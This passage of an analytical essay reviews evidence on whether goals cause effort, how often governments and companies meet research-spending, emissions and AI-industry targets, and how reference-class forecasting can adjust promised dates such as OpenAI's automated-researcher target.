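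Goals can also encourage cheating. In a 2004 experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, participants with a specific, difficult goal were more likely to misreport their results, especially when they had narrowly missed it. At the American retailer Sears, repair staff with a sales quota of $147 an hour charged customers for work they didn't need. In other experiments, people with difficult goals chose riskier gambles and made larger demands in negotiations.

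According to CBS News, Locke and Latham replied that their critics relied too much on anecdotes and had abandoned good scholarship. They accepted the result on cheating but asked, "is this a typical finding?" They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. Their remedies for dishonesty included better control systems and firing offenders.

In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) answered that the finding was not typical because most experiments gave participants no opportunity to cheat. They also added the example of General Motors, which had 28.2% of the American market in 2002 and set a goal of 29%. Executives wore pins with that number on them, and the company then offered such generous loans and discounts that it lost money on the cars it sold. Latham and Locke responded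 again with *Science and Ethics: What Should Count as Evidence Against the Use of Goal Setting?* (2009).

Locke and Latham are right that the company stories prove little. Sears and General Motors had many other problems, and cases chosen because they ended in disaster are weak evidence that goals are harmful. But Locke and Latham's critics have the better argument about the experiments. An experiment can't show how often goals lead people to cheat or neglect something important if its participants can't do either.

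Cheating makes a goal look achieved without the effort or the result, so forecasters have reason to be cautious when a company grades itself, as OpenAI did with its research intern goal. Narrow focus is consistent with real effort towards the goal, but people divert some of that effort from work that nobody measures.

### Newer experiments

Newer studies still find that goals help, but usually by less than the older meta-analyses suggest. In *Goals, Expectations, and Performance*, published in *Management Science*, participants counted the ones in tables of zeros and ones. Choosing a goal first led them to complete 6.5% more tables, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

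When the researchers encouraged participants to choose a more ambitious or more attainable goal, participants changed their goals by about 25%, but their average output stayed much the same. Some people worked longer to reach a higher goal, while others did less once they had reached theirs. This conflicts with Locke and Latham's claim that harder goals lead people to produce more, although Locke and Latham could reply that people who had just raised a goal at someone else's suggestion were not committed to it.

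Participants' goals also mostly reflected what they expected to do, and on average they gave themselves a 78% chance of success. Those who practised on easier tables expected more of themselves and completed 17% more than those who practised on hard ones, whether or not they set a goal. If organisations behave similarly, their goals are more useful as evidence of what they expect than as a cause of what they do.

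In a field experiment at small cassava-processing firms in Ghana, workers learned to track their daily production, and some then set daily goals. The goals were not binding and carried no financial reward, but production rose by 16%, according to myScience's *Goal setting improves performance and productivity in small businesses*. The increase was almost the same as in the German library, where the work was also simple and easy to count.

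*The Effect of Reminders for Self-Set Goals on Productivity* (Abel, Harigaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment that found a smaller effect. The researchers asked 10,187 volunteers who advise farmers in Rwanda to set goals, then sent some of them text reminders. Reminders during the normal working period raised productivity by 0.08 standard deviations, about a fifth of the smallest effect in Locke and Latham's range. Late reminders had no effect. Because all the participants had set goals, the experiment did not measure the effect of goal-setting itself, which may be larger. Reminders had the largest effect on people with moderately ambitious goals, which fits the results for stretch goals better than the idea that harder goals are always better.

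### Evidence on research teams

Goals seem to improve the performance of groups as well as individuals. Elegant Hack's *The effect of goal setting on group performance* summarises a 2011 meta-analysis, which found that groups with specific, difficult goals did better than groups with vague or easy ones. Task complexity made no significant difference, so the results may also apply to research. Individual goals harmed group performance when they concerned each member's own results instead of their contribution to the group. The meta-analysis also found few recent field studies in organisations.

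Evidence from research and development is especially thin. In R&D Today's *Managing the front end of innovation*, a researcher who studied a pharmaceutical company describes how the company tried to achieve radical innovations. The study found that a key factor was the teams' goal orientation, meaning whether they were more interested in learning or in performing well. This fits the results on learning goals, but goal orientation depends partly on temperament, and a company cannot change it simply by announcing a target.

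The best evidence on how goals affect research effort still comes from individual cases, such as OpenAI's reorganisation around an automated researcher, because none of the experiments described here randomly assigned goals to some research laboratories and not others. In such cases, nobody knows what the organisation would have done without the goal.

### Setting a goal and announcing one

In these experiments, the people given the goal do the work themselves, know what counts as success, and usually find out quickly how they are doing. When a company announces a goal to investors or journalists, its researchers may have no new instructions.

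A public promise may still help. Locke and Latham list public commitment among the things that make people more determined to reach a goal, because breaking a promise is embarrassing. But while an individual can keep a promise by working harder, a chief executive needs thousands of other people to act. Gou could promise a million robots in a speech without any factory manager having to install a certain number by a certain month.

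The experiments support the claim that a goal can cause effort when the people doing the work are committed to it, get feedback and have the means to pursue it. A forecaster can look for signs of these conditions inside a company, such as interim targets, regular reviews and a budget that managers protect when money or chips are short. None of the experiments tested whether announcing a goal is enough by itself. To test that, researchers would have to randomly choose which companies make an announcement, and few would agree to take part.

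## How often organisations meet their targets and how well they forecast

A forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often similar organisations have met similar targets. Governments met 2 of 112 targets for national research spending, while companies reported meeting 61% of a large group of emissions targets. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in how much control governments and companies had over the result and how freely they could choose their targets. Neither rate applies directly to an AI company.

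### Targets for national research spending

Most rich countries have had a target for research intensity, the total that governments, firms and universities spend on research and development as a share of GDP. *Wishful thinking about R&D policy targets* (Carvalho, 2018) followed 112 of these targets, dating from 1990 to 2011 and set by 45 countries and the EU. Only Finland and Denmark met one, according to Carvalho's article in Research Europe (2018).

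Carvalho, in *Goals-based R&D policy*, reports that countries missed 67% of the targets by 40% to 100% of the planned increase. A country that starts at 1.5% of GDP and aims for 2.5% misses by 40% if it reaches 2.1%, and by 100% if it stays at 1.5%. In another 17% of cases, research intensity fell. The UK, for example, aimed for 2.5% by 2014 but was at 1.72% in 2012, lower than in 2009, according to City AM's *Government on track to miss its own R&D target*.

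These 112 cases are not independent, because countries often set several targets, many EU members adopted the same 3%, and the 2008 financial crisis hit nearly all of these countries at once. Still, two successes are too few for bad luck to explain.

Governments also tended to copy their targets. Carvalho traces the 3% figure to the 1960s and calls it "a kind of magical number". Some countries aimed for the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, although that average changes over time. A target copied from elsewhere is weak evidence of what a government plans to spend.

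### Why governments miss these targets

A government sets its own research budget, but firms do most of the research. Businesses accounted for 66.5% of the EU's research spending in 2024, universities for 21.4% and government bodies for 10.8%, according to Eurostat's *EU spending on R&D exceeded €403 billion in 2024* (2025). Governments also pay for some of the research at universities and firms, but *EU government budget allocations for R&D rise by 60%+ over decade* (Ergocun, 2026) puts their research budgets at only 0.69% of GDP in 2025.

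Governments don't control GDP, and research intensity rises only if research spending grows faster than the economy. The EU's research spending, not adjusted for inflation, grew by 62% between 2014 and 2024, but its research intensity rose by only 0.1 percentage points because GDP grew almost as fast. A recession doesn't reliably raise research intensity, since firms tend to cut research when the economy shrinks.

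The EU first set its 3% target in 2002, with a deadline of 2010, and wanted two-thirds of the money to come from the private sector (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Share of technological breakdown*, 2025). The latest figure in Eurostat's comparison is 2.24%, for 2024 (Capital, *România a cheltuit peste 10 miliarde de lei pentru cercetare în 2025*). Only six countries had reached 3%. The deadline is now 2030, and the European Commission estimates that meeting it would take another €560 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU faces €560b R&D shortfall as innovation bottlenecks stifle growth*, 2026). At the pace of the last decade, the EU would need about 75 more years to reach the target. If governments closed the gap alone, they would have to more than double their research budgets.

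Governments' lack of control over research spending only partly excuses their missed targets. *How to fix the EU's R&D statistics* (van Pottelsberghe, 2008) reports that most member states had cut public research spending over the previous decade while claiming to support the 3% target. Governments across the OECD cut their research budgets again, by 3.7% in 2024 and 2.7% in 2025 after inflation, according to IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026). Meanwhile, research spending at 60 of the world's largest corporate R&D investors was 13.9% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, led by software and hardware firms. If research intensity starts to rise, the AI boom will probably have contributed more than the targets.

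A company controls its own research budget, so 2% is far too low a base rate for a pledge like OpenAI's to commit 20% of its compute. The figure is a better reason for caution about goals that depend on what thousands of other organisations choose to do, such as Mechanize's aim of automating the whole economy.

### Corporate emissions targets

Companies have much more control over their own emissions. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) studied 1,041 companies with greenhouse gas reduction targets due in 2020. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. The average target was a 24% cut.

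By their own reports, 633 companies met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320 had not reached their targets when they stopped reporting on them. Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when 2020 arrived, and had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

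The success rate depends heavily on how a forecaster counts those 320 companies. Jiang and colleagues could check some of them using emissions the companies later disclosed, and found that 63.2% of those they checked would have missed their targets.

| Treatment of the 320 dropped targets | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 88% |
| Assume that 63.2% of them missed | 72% |
| Count all of them as missed | 61% |

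The 72% is probably the best estimate, although the companies that Jiang and colleagues could check may differ from the rest. It may be too high, because they excluded companies that stopped reporting emissions data and because the pandemic reduced many companies' activity in 2020.

A forecaster who relied on news coverage would have been far too optimistic. The media covered the outcome at 48 of the companies that met their targets and three of those that missed them, which would suggest a success rate of 94%. Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of dropped targets. Of the companies that missed their targets and whose sustainability reports Jiang and colleagues found, only a third acknowledged the failure in those reports.

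Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on companies' share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings, although announcing a target had improved both media sentiment and ratings. The media covered three of the failures. Two of these, at Kraft Heinz and FedEx, made headlines, and both companies' shares did unusually badly over the following two weeks. Two cases are weak evidence, but all three companies had admitted their failures themselves, so other companies may have learned not to admit theirs.

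Most companies met these targets, even though they faced little penalty for missing them. A target with no penalty for failure can still be a good forecast if the company chose something it expected to do anyway. But the success rate may be lower for targets due in 2030. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set their targets later tended to have worse environmental records, perhaps because they had seen that nobody punished failure. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies had a climate target by 2025, and that many of those targets are at risk.

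### The milestones in China's 2017 AI plan

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for a "core" AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

Whether China met its 2020 milestone of 150 billion yuan depends on what counts as the core AI industry. Xinhua reported that a research institute under the industry ministry put the whole AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan that year, twice the milestone. This was up 15.1% on 2019, which implies about 263 billion yuan for that year. But a vice minister had put the core industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). By that measure, the core industry would have had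 to nearly triple in a year to reach the milestone.

Other estimates differ just as much. The Internet Society of China had forecast a market of 71 billion yuan for 2020 (Xinhua, *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020*, 2019), while an industry association counted 325.1 billion yuan for that year (Synced, *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper*, 2021).

The result for 2025 is much clearer. The industry minister put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 milestone and already above the 2030 one.

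Officials may have widened the definition over time. By the ministry's figures, the average Chinese AI company became about ten times as large between 2019 and 2025. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City” with Core Industries* (2025) put the city's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, half the national total, which suggests that the national total grew by about 70% in 2025. A boom could also explain growth that fast. Even if a wider definition had doubled the 2025 figure, China would still have comfortably passed 400 billion yuan.

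An industry's size does not measure its research. The plan also called for "major breakthroughs" in the basic theory of AI by 2025, but gave no numerical measure for judging them.

### Whether the successful targets were easy

Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious an emissions target was and whether the company missed it, so easy targets don't explain which companies succeeded. Easy targets could still explain why so many companies succeeded. If nearly all the targets were modest, a slightly harder one would be only slightly more likely to be missed. Companies chose their own targets, presumably after working out what they could manage. They could also make part of the emissions cut by buying renewable electricity, without changing how they worked.

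It is hard to say even in hindsight how difficult China's first milestone was, because the plan gave no baseline figure for 2017. A private research firm estimated the industry's size that year at 15.2 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), so the industry would have had to grow tenfold in three years. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China’s AI Dream* took that growth as a sign of China's high expectations. The milestone would have been far less demanding by the ministry institute's much broader count, which is also the count that shows it was met.

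The later milestones benefited from a worldwide boom that the plan's drafters could not have counted on in 2017. Research intensity does not benefit in the same way, because growth in the rest of the economy lowers it.

A country can meet a research target when the method of measurement changes. After missing a target of spending 2.5% of GDP on research and development, the UK set a goal of 2.4% by 2027. In 2022 its statistics office changed how it estimated research by small firms, which was probably an improvement. The new figures put the country above 2.4% years early, although the change didn't add any research.

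Very difficult targets are met much less often. In the airline simulation, fewer than a fifth of participants reached the stretch goal or came close. OpenAI's goal of building an automated researcher is also difficult, although OpenAI, like the companies with emissions targets, will judge for itself whether it has succeeded.

### How people predict their own projects

An organisation may set a target that it doesn't expect to reach, so a missed target isn't necessarily a bad forecast. Researchers have tested people's forecasts more directly by asking them what they expect.

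In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. In the best-known test, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 university students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The researchers also asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and the average answer was 48.6 days, about a week less than the students actually took.

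When students thought aloud while making predictions, they talked mostly about their plans for the task and very little about earlier tasks that had run late. Students who had to recall those earlier tasks and connect them with the new one were no longer too optimistic. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish weren't too optimistic either.

Students were also far too confident in their forecasts. In another study, Buehler and colleagues asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% certain they would finish an academic project. Only 13%, 19% and 45%, respectively, finished by those dates.

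Students working alone are a poor model of a company, which has project managers and records of past delays. But a company's project has many parts that depend on one another, so one late part can delay the whole project. The company's public dates may also be wrong because managers chose them to win funding or to hurry researchers along, as DARPA's Clint Kelly did.

### What finance chiefs predict well and badly

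Senior managers are overconfident too, at least about the stock market. *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, used Duke University's quarterly survey of American chief financial officers. Over ten years, the executives made more than 13,300 forecasts of the next year's return on the S&P 500. Each time, they gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but did so only 36% of the time.

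If returns follow a bell curve and the executives' ranges had the right midpoint, the ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide. The 13,300 forecasts are less evidence than they seem, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and the 2008 crash made many of them wrong together. Finance chiefs also can't control the stock market, but those who gave overly narrow ranges for it tended to do the same for their own firms' prospects, and their firms invested and borrowed more.

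Finance chiefs are much better at predicting what their firms will spend. *Expectations and Investment* (2016), by Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer, compared answers to the same Duke survey with what firms later invested. Executives who expected faster earnings growth planned more investment, and their firms did invest more. But their earnings expectations were wrong in predictable ways, tending to be too optimistic after good results, as if recent growth would continue.

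A firm's plan can be a good guide to its spending even if the forecast behind the plan is wrong. Managers decide how much to invest, but earnings also depend on customers and competitors. For example, an AI laboratory that orders chips because it expects a breakthrough will probably get them whether or not the breakthrough comes.

### Prediction markets inside companies

A company can also forecast by running a prediction market, in which staff trade shares that pay out only if a certain event occurs. If a share that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, traders collectively think the event has roughly a 70% chance.

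In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials company. At Google, about 1,500 employees traded on some 270 questions, including whether projects would finish on time. Ford's markets included some that forecast its weekly car sales. Across the three companies, the markets beat the experts' forecasts, cutting the mean squared error by up to 25%. A 25% cut corresponds to a typical error about 13% smaller, because the measure squares each error.

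Google's internal prediction market overestimated the chances of outcomes that would be good for Google. The bias shrank over time because experienced traders bet against it and less skilled ones dropped out. So even employees who know the work and gain from being accurate can share their company's optimism, though less so with practice.

Most questions in these markets resolved within weeks or months, which gave traders plenty of feedback. Someone who bets on a date three years away may change jobs before finding out whether they were right. Outsiders also rarely see the prices. If an AI company published its employees' odds of meeting a target along with the target, forecasters would have much better evidence than the target alone provides.

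### Correcting a promised date

Kahneman and Tversky proposed correcting for the planning fallacy by looking first at how similar projects turned out, and then at the details of the project at hand. Planners now call this reference-class forecasting.

Kahneman learned from his own mistake the value of comparing a project with similar ones. In the 1970s he was part of a team in Israel writing a school course on decision-making, which its members estimated would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years.

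In 2004 the British transport department began using the method for construction budgets, with advice from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects. For a railway, planners had to add 40% to the estimated cost to have a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance.

The same method works for dates. Suppose that in January 2027 a company promises a new system within 24 months. A forecaster finds ten similar promises and divides the time each project took by the time its developers had allowed. In this invented example, the ratios are 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0, and the developers abandoned the other two projects. Multiplying the 24 months by these ratios gives a range of dates:

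| Date | Months after the promise | Similar projects finished by then | Chance of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 (the promised date) | 24 | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| March 2030 | 38 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| June 2031 | 53 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| January 2033 | 72 | 8 of 10 | 80% |

A fifth of the similar projects never finished, so there is no date by which completion is 90% likely. A forecaster who left out the abandoned projects would get almost the same middle estimate but would wrongly treat completion by 2033 as certain.

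The forecaster can also update the estimate as time passes. If the company still hasn't finished just after January 2030, its project has taken longer than four of the ten. Of the six that remain, two never finished, so the chance that the company never finishes rises from 20% to 33%. The date by which it has an even chance of finishing moves from March 2030 to June 2031.

The forecaster should do this before adjusting for anything special about the project, such as a working prototype. Large adjustments need good evidence, because nearly every team believes its own project is unusual.

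### Technologies with few precedents

Nobody has built an automated AI researcher, so forecasters have no earlier examples to look back on, as British planners did with dozens of railways. Forecasters have to decide which other projects are similar enough, and that choice can determine the forecast.

OpenAI set its March 2028 target for building an automated researcher 29 months in advance. Driverless taxis took a median of 2.2 times as long as promised in the three cases where a service eventually appeared, and the same ratio would move OpenAI's date to early 2031. OpenAI says it met its target for a research intern on time, and doing so again would leave the date at March 2028. DARPA failed to produce machine intelligence in the 1980s, and a similar outcome would mean that OpenAI doesn't succeed at all. All three comparisons are defensible, but none rests on more than three cases.

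Small reference classes are also likely to be biased, because projects that a company quietly dropped are hard to find, as with the 320 emissions targets. Conditions change too. If AI agents speed up the research needed to build their successors, forecasts based on past delays will be too pessimistic. But if the remaining work is mostly the kind agents still do badly, such as choosing what to study, delays could be just as long as before.

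The method can't give a precise date, but it is still useful here because it makes forecasters include the possibility of a long delay or failure. For OpenAI's target, the precedents support a range from 2028 to well into the 2030s, with a real chance that the company never reaches the goal as it first described it.
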